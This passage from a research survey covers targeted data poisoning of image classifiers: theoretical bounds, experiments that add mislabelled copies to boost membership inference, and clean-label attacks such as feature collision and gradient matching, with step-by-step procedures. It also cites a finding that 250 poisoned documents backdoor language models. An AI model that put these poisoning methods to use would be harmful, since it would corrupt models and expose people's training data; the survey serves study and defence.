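c(1 + c) / ((k + c)(k + 1 + c))

where c is the ridge divided by the similarity. They fitted c ≈ 3.5 to the detectability measured at one to eight near-duplicates, with an R² of 0.74. At that value, eight near-duplicates leave 11% of the record's original effect on the average score. The fit is only rough: for one near-duplicate, the model predicts a fall of 0.18 in the membership advantage, and the measured fall was 0.23.

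To handle conflicting labels, Liu and colleagues also assume that the curve is S-shaped and steepest where the total evidence is zero or negative. A few conflicting copies would move the target onto the steep part and make its record more influential, but many would push it past that part and make the record less influential again. Membership inference should therefore become easier and then harder as the number of conflicting copies rises.

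The experimenters tested this with up to 256 conflicting copies per target, which enlarged the training set by about a quarter. The gain in membership advantage levelled off at about 0.30 instead of declining as predicted. They suggest that two changes cancelled out. The average difference between in-models and out-models fell from a peak of 3.64 near 32 copies to 3.01 at 256, but the scatter among models also fell by about 15% over that range, so the two groups remained equally easy to tell apart. The experimenters chose this comparison after seeing the data and call it suggestive.

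The failure counts against kernel regression too, since the difference in the worked example also shrinks at high doses. The scale of measurement may be part of the explanation. Networks usually train on cross-entropy loss. A model with complete freedom at one input would minimise this loss by matching its confidence in each label to that label's share of the examples there. With m mislabelled copies, an in-model would give the correct label a confidence of 1/(m + 1), which is 6% at 16 copies and 0.4% at 256, and an out-model would give it almost none. On a logarithmic scale, such as the one Liu and colleagues used, 0.4% can still be far from almost zero. Detectability can therefore stay high even when both kinds of model give the wrong label, as with the picture of a ship that Tramèr and colleagues poisoned. The plateau therefore does not refute the prediction that the record determines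 the label only at a small dose.

### How many poisons it takes to break a prediction

These models describe particular learning algorithms. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) instead considers how many poisons would defeat any algorithm on a given input. Let n be the smallest number of clean records from which the most data-efficient learner can label the input reliably. The paper conjectures that an adversary who changes N/n records in a training set of size N, up to a constant factor, can reduce any learner to guessing on that input. For example, if the best learner needs 5,000 records to recognise a certain photograph, a training set of 50,000 would tolerate on the order of ten poisons.

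A defender can achieve this scaling by splitting the training set into N/n parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. Each poisoned example affects only the part that contains it, so the adversary has to corrupt a fixed fraction of the parts to change the vote. The conjecture is that no defence can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

In the conjecture, the adversary knows the distribution of clean data and can insert or remove records. The conjecture also restricts how the learner depends on its data. For example, swapping two labels in the training set must swap them in the predictions. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three artificial problems and leave the general case open.

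One of the three, instance memorisation, is the purest case of memorisation. There are M equally likely inputs, and knowing one input's label doesn't help predict another's, so a learner can only memorise. It needs a number of records proportional to M before the target input is likely to have appeared. To make the learner fail on that input, the adversary deletes every record of it, which is on average N/M of the N records. With 50,000 records and 50,000 possible inputs, that is one record.

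The proof therefore removes the target's record and adds no poisons. Adding poisons can work nearly as well. If the adversary adds as many mislabelled copies of the target as there are correct ones, the data favour neither label, and the learner will be right about the target at most half the time. Accuracy on other inputs does not fall, because inputs share no information. But this setting leaves almost no room to increase memorisation, because with ten labels every such record already has a memorisation score of about 0.9, as do randomly labelled records.

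The conjecture guarantees nothing about other inputs, and the remaining proofs use poisons that would do widespread damage. In one problem, each class consists of a single input, and the learner must work out which label belongs to each. The adversary swaps two labels throughout the training set. With ten classes, this changes a fifth of the records, and a learner that fits the poisoned labels will be wrong on both classes, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to 80%. In the other problem, the points in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the adversary moves all of one class's training inputs towards the target.

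*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that even if each of several inputs has a set of poisons that works on it alone, there may be no single set that affects them all, so the doses for separate targets can't always be added together. N/n is also an upper limit on how many poisons the best defence can tolerate, so ordinary training may fail with far fewer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, although the larger models trained on far more clean text.

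### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theorists have proved bounds that hold for every data distribution. These theorists measure the flexibility of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The adversary sees the training set and the target, and may replace a share η of the records.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proves that when some classifier in the family makes no errors on clean data, the lowest achievable probability of error on the target is proportional to dη. In the more realistic agnostic case, even the best classifier in the family makes some errors. This case remained open until *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that the unavoidable error beyond that of the best classifier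 is proportional to √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For small η, √(dη) is much larger than dη. For example, if dη is 0.0001, √(dη) is 0.01.

The square root comes from a problem about a biased coin. A learner sees a series of tosses and has to predict one more, and an adversary who knows the result of that toss may alter a share η of the series. To do well on honest data, the learner must mostly predict tails when the probability of heads is ½ − √η and mostly predict heads when it is ½ + √η. Its predictions must therefore change substantially over an interval of width 2√η, so somewhere in that interval, a shift of η in the probability of heads must change the probability of predicting heads by an amount proportional to √η. The adversary can produce such a shift in whichever direction makes the learner more likely to be wrong. With d coins, each accounts for 1/d of the data, so an adversary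 who alters only the target coin's tosses can alter a share dη of them.

A learner must make random choices to achieve this rate. A deterministic learner's prediction switches abruptly from tails to heads at some point, and with a nearly fair coin the adversary can push the data across that point by altering a few tosses. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least twice the best achievable error on some distribution. For a nearly fair coin, that means the learner is wrong almost every time.

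These bounds give little guidance about a network trained on CIFAR-10. Sixteen poisons in 50,000 records make η = 0.00032. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that fit random labels on the whole training set, which suggests a VC dimension d of at least 50,000. Then dη is at least 16, and the bound shows only that the error could be large. Even for a simple family with d = 10, the explicit upper bound of Chornomaz and colleagues, 36√(dη) × log(e/(dη)), exceeds 1 unless the adversary controls fewer than about one record in two million.

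Both bounds concern targeted misclassification. The target is a fresh example drawn independently of the training set, so neither bound compares a model trained on the target with one trained without it. The error is an average over possible targets, each with its own poisoned training set. It counts only the prediction on the intended target, so it doesn't measure whether the attack damages other predictions.

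## Experiments that raise the memorisation of a training record

Kernel regression predicts that a few mislabelled copies of an ordinary training image can make a model's answer depend on that image's own record. Several groups have added such copies to the training sets of real networks. Most wanted to make membership inference easier, so they measured how well an outsider could tell whether the record was in the training set, usually from the model's confidence. They seldom reported the models' predicted labels, so their results are only indirect evidence about the memorisation score.

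### Mislabelled copies make records easy to detect

Tramèr and colleagues picked 250 random targets from the CIFAR-10 training set. For each target, they chose a random wrong label and added 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of the target with that label. They then trained 128 networks, each on all the poisons and a random half of the 50,000 original images, so that each target's original record was in the training set of half the networks. They attacked each network in turn with a likelihood-ratio test of membership, using the other 127 as in-models (trained with the target's original record) and out-models (trained without it).

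Without poisons, the test found 7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. One mislabelled copy multiplied that share by 1.75, and eight copies, about 0.03% of the images each network trained on, raised it to 59%. Poisoning also lowered the false-positive rate at which the test found half of the members, from 24% to 0.05%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning raised the share of members found from 22% to 69%.

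Poisoning might work only on unusual images, and an average over random targets could hide this. To check, the experimenters ran the test on every CIFAR-10 record and picked out the 5% that were easiest to detect and the 5% that were hardest. They then trained new networks for the comparison, because the records had been chosen partly by luck. On the hardest records, the test identified 0.1% of members without poisoning, no better than guessing, and 43% when each record had four mislabelled copies. On the easiest, it identified 73% without poisoning, and poisoning changed little. The easy records tended to be outliers already, such as a bird that the dataset labels as a cat.

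Membership in such groups can vary with the random seed used in training. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) repeated the likelihood-ratio test on CIFAR-10 in 12 runs that differed only in their seeds, at a much stricter false-positive rate of 0.001%. The number of records flagged as exposed in every run fell sharply as more runs were included. Tramèr and colleagues chose their groups by averaging over 128 networks and measured the effect on new ones, so their comparison is fairly safe, but another laboratory might not pick the same 5%.

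The choice of wrong label made little difference as long as every copy of a target had the same one. With four copies, a random wrong label worked slightly better than the wrong class to which a trained network assigned the highest or lowest probability. When the four copies had four different wrong labels, detection at low false-positive rates was worse than with no poisoning. Tramèr and colleagues explain that such copies push the network to spread its confidence over many classes, and one more record hardly changes that.

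The experimenters also detected more members with exact mislabelled copies than with any of the altered copies they tried. They altered the copies by adding noise, by rotating and shifting them, and by adjusting their pixels to maximise a trained network's confidence in the correct label.

The adversary does not need the exact training image. In another experiment, it had only the target's nearest neighbour in the dataset, often the same object from another angle. It added four mislabelled copies of this neighbour, then used the model's confidence on the neighbour to guess whether the target had been in the training set. The share of members it found was lower than with the exact image, by a factor of less than 1.6. Strictly, this measures the influence of the target's record on another image. The result suggests that mislabelled copies make the network sensitive to any correctly labelled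 record close to them.

The method also works on data other than images. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small network on Adult, a set of 48,842 census-style records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their adversary knew everything about a target except the recorded gender, and poisoned the training set with mislabelled copies of the target's record in both male and female versions. With 16 poisons per target, the adversary correctly identified 30% of the women among the targets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1% without poisons. The poisoned network's output therefore depended on the record's contents as well as on its presence in the training set.

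### Detection without memorisation of the label

None of these figures is a memorisation score, and the two can differ widely, as a picture of a ship in the same experiments shows. The ship was an ordinary target before poisoning. Without poisons, in-models gave the correct label a confidence of 99.99% to 100%, and out-models gave it 99.98% to 100%. Both kinds of model labelled the picture "ship", so its memorisation score was about 0, and nobody could have detected the record.

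With 16 mislabelled copies, a model's confidence revealed whether it had trained on the ship's own record, but nearly every model probably gave the copies' wrong label either way.

| Reading | Probable result for the ship with 16 mislabelled copies |
|---|---|
| Fitting the target | Failure: the share of out-models that give the correct label falls from about 1 to about 0 |
| Raising the memorisation score | Failure: the score is about 0 before and after, and in-models no longer give the correct label |
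| Targeted misclassification | Success: nearly all out-models give the adversary's label |

Memorisation could instead be measured by confidence, which is arguably less crude than counting labels. For the ship, the difference in average confidence could have been at most 0.285, and only if every in-model had been at the top of its range, 28.5%, and every out-model at zero. On the logarithmic scale that the test uses, however, the record's influence grew enormously. Whether this growth counts as memorisation depends on whether one cares about the evidence a record leaves in the model or the answer the model gives.

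The ship result covers one example at the highest dose. At smaller doses, the label that models gave the ship may have depended on whether its record was in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues reported detection rates and confidences at each dose, but not how often models trained with and without the record gave each label.

Detection can also mislead if the tester does not know what the adversary added. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes poisons that make a membership test give a high score to a record that was never in the training set. It proves that when such poisoning succeeds, the better a test performs on clean data, the more the poisons can distort its results. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the same poisons to the training sets of in-models and out-models, so that only the target's record differed.

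### Adapting the dose to each target

An adversary who sees only labels cannot exploit small differences in confidence, so Chaudhari and colleagues had to find poisons that change the predicted label. This brings their experiments closer to the memorisation score. They first added mislabelled copies of the target and ran an existing label-only test, which estimates how far an input is from the boundary at which the model's label changes. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test found 1.1% of members without poisons and 0% with them. The confidence-based test, at the same false-positive rate, improves from 16.2% to 91.4% when each target has eight mislabelled copies.

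They attributed the failure to using one dose for all targets. A number of copies that is right for one image is too many for another. Their adversary instead finds a dose for each target:

1. Train eight out-models on data like the victim's, with no poisons.
2. Average their confidence in the target's correct label.
3. If the average is above 15%, add one mislabelled copy, train new out-models and measure again.
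4. Stop once the average reaches 15% or less, or after six rounds.

The adversary does not need to train in-models to choose the dose, because in-models lose confidence in the correct label more slowly than out-models do as copies accumulate. Stopping as soon as the out-models fail therefore gives the best chance of leaving the in-models correct. The adversary can handle many targets at once by training networks on random halves of the data and adjusting each target's dose after each round.

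The researchers tested the method on 500 random targets per dataset. Each target was in the training data of half of the 64 victim networks. To guess membership, the adversary requested labels for the target and 64 slightly altered versions, then counted the wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, an adaptive dose averaging 1.4 copies per target let the adversary find 22.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 8.1% for the best fixed dose. Allowing more than four copies per target did not improve the result. Averaged over all false-positive rates, the adaptive dose did no better than one copy for every target, so its advantage is at low false-positive rates.

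These figures allow a rough estimate of the memorisation gain. The simplest label-only test classifies a record as part of the training set if the model labels it correctly. When half of the models trained on each target, this test's accuracy is one half plus half the average memorisation score. Chaudhari and colleagues report an accuracy of 57.7% on clean CIFAR-10 networks, which implies an average score of 0.15. The same conversion gives an advantage for their own test that can be compared with the clean score.

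| Dataset | Average copies per target | Memorisation score without poisons | Advantage of the label test with poisons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes) | 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

The last column probably overstates the average memorisation gain somewhat, because the test with poisons also used the labels of the altered versions. But the averages include targets whose scores were already high and could not rise much, so the true gain could be above or below the 0.25 threshold. It is also unclear whether in-models gave the correct label more than half the time, which the decision rule requires. If out-models on CIFAR-10 were right about 10% of the time and the score was 0.37, in-models would have been right about 47% of the time.

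Traffic signs are the most encouraging case for an adversary, because clean networks hardly memorised them, yet poisoning made the label depend noticeably on the record. They also needed the most copies, as kernel regression predicts for targets whose labels the rest of the data strongly supports. On CIFAR-100, the average of 0.6 means that many targets needed no poison, because clean out-models already gave the correct label low enough confidence.

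The method worked about equally well on three sizes of ResNet. On VGG-16, a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet, it identified 29.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Purchase-100, a table of shopping records, the figure for a two-layer network was 45.8%. More capacity to memorise seems to help the adversary, although VGG-16 also differed in its architecture and prior training.

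Chaudhari and colleagues also offer a theory of why too many copies fail. It treats training as a random draw that favours models with fewer errors, and assumes that the label of the target depends only on its own record and the poisons. Each record at the target then multiplies the chance of its label by a factor q, which is larger when training fits the data more tightly. With C classes and k mislabelled copies, the probabilities of the correct label are

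p_in = q / (qᵏ + q + C − 2)

p_out = 1 / (qᵏ + C − 1).

For example, if q = 20 and there are ten classes, one copy makes in-models right 42% of the time and out-models 3%, for a memorisation score of 0.38. With two copies, in-models are right 5% of the time and out-models 0.2%, and the score falls to 0.04. The measured detection rate also rises and then falls as copies are added, though less abruptly.

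According to these formulas, in-models are right at most half the time once there is a single mislabelled copy, since the record and the copy then have one vote each. If that held for real networks, no dose would satisfy the decision rule. But the formulas leave out every other image in the training set. In kernel regression, those images add a fraction of a vote for the correct label, which is enough to break the tie in the record's favour. Only counting labels can show whether a real network behaves more like the formulas or like kernel regression.

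### Replications

In *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack on confidences with 250 CIFAR-10 targets and a different network, ResNet-18. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the test scores a random member higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. One mislabelled copy per target raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.92, and two copies raised it to 0.96. They used only 20 networks, so the exact values are less certain than those of the original experiment.

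The main question was whether adding a trigger to the poisons would let an adversary get the same result without lowering accuracy. In one version, the poisons had a small visible pattern and a wrong label. The networks learned to give the wrong label to about 95% of inputs with the pattern, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the AUC was 0.57, slightly below that of clean networks. A plausible reason is that the network associated the wrong label with the pattern and didn't change how it treated the original image. If so, a mislabelled copy affects the target's record only when the network has no features except the target's own to associate with the label.

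In 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack as a counterpart to their near-duplicate experiments, using a small ResNet-9 network and eight conflicting copies of each of 48 targets. Membership advantage, which is twice the amount by which AUC exceeds 0.5, rose by 0.24, from 0.55 to 0.79, among the 24 targets that were easiest to detect, as judged with separate networks. On the same scale, Goto and colleagues saw a rise from 0.20 to 0.84 with a single copy. Some of the difference may come from the choice of targets, since Tramèr and colleagues found that poisoning has the greatest effect on hard-to-detect records, which Liu and colleagues' figure leaves out.

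The effect varied across settings. With VGG-11, another image network, conflicting copies raised the advantage by 0.30 on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.07 on CIFAR-100. The advantage had little room to rise on CIFAR-100. Near-duplicates with the correct label lowered it by 0.76, so the selected targets must have had an advantage of at least 0.76 before poisoning. Conflicting text had no measurable effect on small language models.

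The replication also shows that the tester must account for the poisons when calibrating the test. When Liu and colleagues calibrated it on networks trained with the same conflicting copies, it found 56% of members at a false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 37% at 7% without poisons. When they calibrated it on clean networks, it found only 13%, because the poisons had lowered the scores of both members and non-members. An auditor who used only the clean calibration would have wrongly concluded that the poisoning protected the targets.

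Liu and colleagues suggest that at high doses, where the rise in advantage levelled off near 0.30, the network confidently predicts the wrong label whether or not the record is in the training data. If so, high advantage and a memorisation score near zero coexist in these networks too, and the ship was not an exception. But Liu and colleagues did not publish separate label counts for in-models and out-models at each dose.

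### Poisoning a whole class

The experiments above targeted single records. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, targeted every training record of a class, such as all airplanes. They took networks that had already learned to extract features from photographs, froze those layers, and trained two new ones on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They added 1,000 poisoned images, mostly other pictures of airplanes with random wrong labels. The wrong labels prevent the network from relying on what airplanes have in common, so it has to learn the details of individual airplane images to fit its training data.

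With ResNet-50 features, the AUC for members of the poisoned class rose from 0.60 to 0.93, averaged over the ten classes. The share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1% rose only from 1.1% to 7.4%, partly because the researchers used a simple test with one threshold for all records. With 100 poisons, a tenth as many, the AUC still rose to 0.71. The poisons had to resemble the training data closely. Pictures from STL-10, a similar collection, raised the AUC by at most 0.07 and sometimes lowered it.

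Chen and colleagues also produced this effect with clean-label poisons. They took images of other classes, such as cats, and altered their pixels slightly until the fixed feature extractor gave them almost the same features as an airplane. A human would still label the altered cat image "cat", so the new layers were trained on airplane-like features labelled "cat". These poisons raised the AUC to 0.86.

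The clean-label attack depends on knowing the feature extractor and on its staying fixed. When Chen and colleagues let training adjust the features, clean-label poisons left the AUC at 0.59, compared with 0.58 for clean networks, because the network learned to tell the altered cats from airplanes. Mislabelled images still raised the AUC to 0.94. The experiments therefore show a working clean-label attack only against models built on a known, fixed extractor. They also did not test whether an attack could target a single record while sparing the rest of its class.

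Tramèr and colleagues also tested poisoning that targeted no particular record or class. The adversary supplied half of the training set and gave all the images in that half the same label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of the other half's records identified as members from 9% to 16%. For the hardest records, the share rose from 0.1% to 3.7%, far below the 43% achieved with four copies aimed at each record.

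### What the poisoning cost in accuracy

All of these groups measured test accuracy, but always with many targets poisoned together.

| Experiment | Poisons | Clean training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, 250 targets | Up to 4,000 | 25,000 | From 92% to 88% |
| Goto and colleagues, 250 targets, one copy each | 250 | 25,000 | From 90.9% to 85.9% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, 500 targets, CIFAR-10 | About 700 | 25,000 | Fall of less than 2% |
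| Liu and colleagues, 48 targets, eight copies each | 384 | About 48,000 | No significant change from 90% |
| Chen and colleagues, one class, mislabelled images, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 10,000 | From 84.8% to 83.2% |

The poisons do not easily explain the drop in accuracy that Goto and colleagues report. With one copy per target, they added one mislabelled image for every hundred clean ones, and accuracy fell by five points. Adding a second copy lowered it by only another 0.09 points. Errors on the targets could account for at most one point, as the test set had 25,000 images. Chaudhari and colleagues saw a smaller drop with almost three times as many poisons. A difference in how Goto and colleagues trained the clean and poisoned networks may be responsible.

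Poisoning for a single target probably lowers accuracy very little. If the four points that Tramèr and colleagues lost were spread evenly over their 250 targets, each would account for 0.016 points, or between one and two of the 10,000 test images. The first target would account for more than this if the loss grows more slowly than the number of poisons, as it may. But even if the loss grew only with the square root of the number of targets, one target would lower accuracy by about 0.25 points, within the half-point margin. These figures are extrapolations, since Tramèr and colleagues did not measure the loss from one target separately. They did repeat the attack with 50 targets and found similar results for detection, so its success does not depend on targeting hundreds of images at once.

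Average accuracy can also hide a large drop in a single class. Chen and colleagues' attack lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. If that loss fell entirely on the poisoned class, which makes up a tenth of the test set, accuracy on that class dropped by 16 points. They note that their attack may go unnoticed if nobody examines the classes separately.

Evidence about the side effects of attacks on single records concerns privacy more than accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues found that membership inference worked no better on records they had not targeted. Liu and colleagues found no average change in advantage across 256 bystanders, but they chose these without regard to their similarity to the targets, so a strong effect on a few close neighbours could have been averaged out. Kernel regression predicts that the harm would fall on close neighbours, and none of these experiments measured accuracy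 on other photographs that resemble a target.

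## Experiments that force a chosen label on an input outside the training set

Most research on targeted poisoning concerns an input that the model never trains on. The adversary picks a photograph, chooses a wrong label for it, and alters training images so that the trained network gives the photograph that label. The threat model in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) explicitly excludes the target, under any label, from the clean training set. These experiments measure misclassification gain, or something close to it, but it is less clear whether they also demonstrate memorisation.

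### One minimisation inside another

The adversary's problem has two levels. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from a given label. The victim trains by minimising the average loss on the training set, poisons included, and ends up with weights θ*. The adversary chooses the poisons to minimise

loss(x, y′; θ*), where θ* minimises the loss on the training set with the poisons in it.

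The poisons affect the adversary's loss only through θ*, so testing one set of candidates exactly means training a whole network.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Witches' Brew* that an adversary who may use any poison can simply insert the target with the label y′, because networks can fit arbitrary labels. The problem becomes hard when the adversary may use only clean-label poisons. Researchers usually cap the change to each pixel at 8 or 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Finding the best poisons under such a cap would require differentiating through the victim's entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. An earlier method, MetaPoison, differentiated through a couple of training steps at a time. Geiping and colleagues put its computation at the equivalent of 8,893 epochs, or passes through the training set. The two best-known attacks avoid this computation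 by solving an easier problem instead.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues introduced feature collision in 2018. The early layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer separates the classes with straight boundaries in feature space. Suppose the target is a picture of a fish and the adversary wants the network to classify it as a dog. The adversary takes a picture of a dog and alters its pixels until its features nearly match those of the fish, while a penalty keeps the picture looking like a dog. A clean network would classify the altered picture as a fish. A human labels it "dog", so training moves the boundary until the picture is on the dog side, and the target, whose features are nearly the same, usually ends up there too.

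The first experiment in "Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks" trained only the last layer of an Inception network, using 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus one poisoned image. In all 1,099 runs, with different targets, the network gave the target the adversary's label. Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at worst. The setup favoured the adversary because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every label.

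A single poison failed when training could adjust all the layers. In a test on CIFAR-10 with an airplane as the target and an altered frog as the poison, the early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of the frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues then made 50 poisons from different pictures and blended the target into each at up to 30% opacity. About 60% of these attacks made a small CIFAR-10 network label a bird as a dog.

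Those results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced a version of the attack that used 50 poisons and succeeded 92% of the time. The success rate fell to 51% when they switched to the usual training algorithm and added random flips and crops of the training images. It was 1.33% against networks trained from scratch, with 500 poisons and pixel changes capped at 8. They also found that some of the original method's poisons looked nothing like their supposed class, so a human checker might not have given them the label the attack needed.

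### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues' attack works on networks trained from scratch. At each training step, every example contributes a gradient, which specifies how the loss on that example changes with each of the network's weights. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss. A mislabelled copy of the target would contribute a gradient that pushes the network towards y′. The adversary cannot insert that copy, but can make other images whose gradients add up to a similar push:

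1. Take a clean, trained network and hold its weights fixed.
2. Compute the gradient for the target with the label y′.
3. Pick some training images that really belong to class y′.
4. Alter their pixels, within the cap, until their combined gradient points as nearly as possible in the same direction.

The victim then trains a new network on the altered dataset. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, every step lowers the loss on the mislabelled target. The adversary aligns the gradients for only one set of weights, and the victim's network passes through many others. But when Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment, its average stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while training on clean data moved the network away from the wrong label.

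On CIFAR-10, the attack altered 500 images, 1% of the training set, with pixel changes capped at 16. It succeeded 90% of the time over ten targets, with eight networks for each. Average test accuracy was 92.08%, compared with 92.22% for clean networks, a loss well within a half-point margin. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images, about 640, succeeded 80% of the time, but this figure is rough because it comes from ten targets with one network each. With the same 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell to 65% for two targets at once and 36% for four.

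The attack is weaker when the adversary makes the poisons on a different architecture from the victim's. With a pixel cap of 8, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded against 45% of new ResNet-18s but only 8% of VGG11s. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured an average success rate of 26% across three architectures. Gradient matching is also old for this field, but *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, still includes it and feature collision among its representative attacks.

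### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates do not show how widely results vary between targets. In its September 2026 version, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tests gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes, pairing each with all nine wrong labels. Each of the 900 attacks used 500 poisoned images and was tested on eight newly trained networks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded on all eight networks and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

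Without running any attacks, the study predicts which targets are hard to poison. It trains 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and scores each target by how often it is labelled correctly across all networks and epochs. Images that clean networks label correctly early and consistently should resist poisoning. To test this, the study attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class, using 72,000 training runs in all. Among planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.83% of the time on the low-scoring ones.

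These are success rates, which differ from misclassification gains when clean networks already sometimes give the adversary's label. For inconsistent targets, the gain could be considerably smaller than the success rate. Clean networks almost never mislabel the consistent targets, so their gains are close to their success rates. The gain for consistent planes is about 0.47, just below the 0.5 threshold. The study also replaced clean images with poisons, which it notes is easier for the adversary than adding poisons.

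A network's confidence at the end of training is a poor substitute for this score. When the adversary wanted planes labelled "bird", the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistent images and 91% of the time on somewhat less consistent ones, even though the trained networks' average confidence in the correct label was above 99.8% for both groups. The score mainly separates the extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen images of one class, its correlation with success was only −0.14, so it explained about 2% of the variation.

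Success also depends on which wrong label the adversary chooses. For ships, the success rate ranged from 67% to 93% depending on the label. To predict such differences, the study measures how large a single gradient step on a clean network's weights must be before the network gives the target the adversary's label. Attacks were harder when the required step was larger, with some exceptions.

With fewer poisons, the gap between targets widens. The study tested this on dogs, which are among the easiest targets with 500 poisons.

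| Poisons (share of the training set) | Success on consistent dogs | Success on inconsistent dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 96% | 99% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 74% | 96% |
| 125 (0.25%) | 59% | 95% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 26% | 66% |

Some targets remain hard to attack even with more poisons. In another set of runs, success on the ten most consistent targets rose only from 64% with 500 poisons to 73% with 2,500. A test that picks targets at random therefore needs enough of them to cover the range of difficulty.

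The predictor failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. With 50 poisons and two choices of wrong label, gradient matching succeeded 66% and 78% of the time on the most consistent images, but 25% and 53% on the least consistent. The study attributes this to underfitting, since networks trained on so few images per class give erratic answers during training. Another possible reason is that with 200 classes, an image that clean networks often misclassify may still be far from the label the adversary wants.

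The study does not report how accurate its poisoned networks are on other inputs. Geiping and colleagues' figures are better evidence of this, but they cover the whole test set and do not give separate results for images that resemble the target.

### Labels for secret inputs

Dataset owners can use the same technique to find out who has trained on their data. In *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), the owner has ten secret "keys", each an image of random pixels paired with a random label from ImageNet's 1,000. Before publishing the dataset, the owner uses gradient matching to alter a small share of it, so that networks trained on it tend to give the keys their labels. A network that wasn't trained on the dataset would match a key's label by chance once in 1,000 tries, and would include it among its ten most likely answers once in 100. If a suspect network does much better,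 it was almost certainly trained on the dataset. Other researchers plant secret sequences in text for the same purpose.

For comparison, Bouaziz and colleagues also inserted labelled copies of the keys directly, and repeated both methods with ordinary test photographs as keys. In each case below, the altered or inserted images made up 0.1% of the training set, and the network was a small vision transformer. Without poisoning, these networks had a test accuracy of 64.2%.

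| Key | Method | Key's label is the top answer | Key's label is in the top ten | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | Labelled copies | 85% | 100% | 63.8% |
| Random pixels | Altered training images | 10% | 87.5% | 64.2% |
| Test photograph | Mislabelled copies | 100% | 100% | 63.6% |
| Test photograph | Altered training images | 0% | 27.5% | 63.9% |

Getting the chosen label into the top ten is enough to identify a dataset, but targeted misclassification requires it to be the top answer. The altered images never achieved this on photographs. Geiping and colleagues reported 80% success on ImageNet, but they used about 640 poisons for one target, whereas this experiment spread about 1,280 across ten keys. Its training procedure also blended pairs of images and distorted them heavily. With a milder procedure, altered images made the chosen label the top answer for 15% of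 photographs and 57.5% of random-pixel keys.

Mislabelled copies were far more effective, but they too worked only in sufficient numbers. About 13 copies per photograph made the wrong label the top answer 57.5% of the time, while about one copy per photograph never did. On CIFAR-10, a single copy made a record much easier to detect, so a number of copies that works with one dataset and training procedure may have no effect with another.

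Any of the accuracy differences in the table could be due to chance. Each figure is an average over four networks whose accuracies differed by up to about one percentage point, so the experiment could have missed a half-point loss.

Networks clearly memorised the random-pixel keys, if all copies of a key count as one record. They gave a key its chosen label 85% of the time when trained with the copies, and would have done so about 0.1% of the time without them. An adversary can therefore make a network memorise a record the adversary invented, with no visible change in accuracy. Doing this with someone else's ordinary photograph is harder, because the rest of the data already predicts its label.

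### Does forcing a label count as memorisation?

The target of a misclassification attack has no memorisation score in these experiments, because no network was trained on it. If the networks memorised anything, it was the poisons. A successful attack shows that the poisons as a group have a large influence on the target, which *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* calls cross-influence. This leaves open whether the poisons have that influence because the network memorised them.

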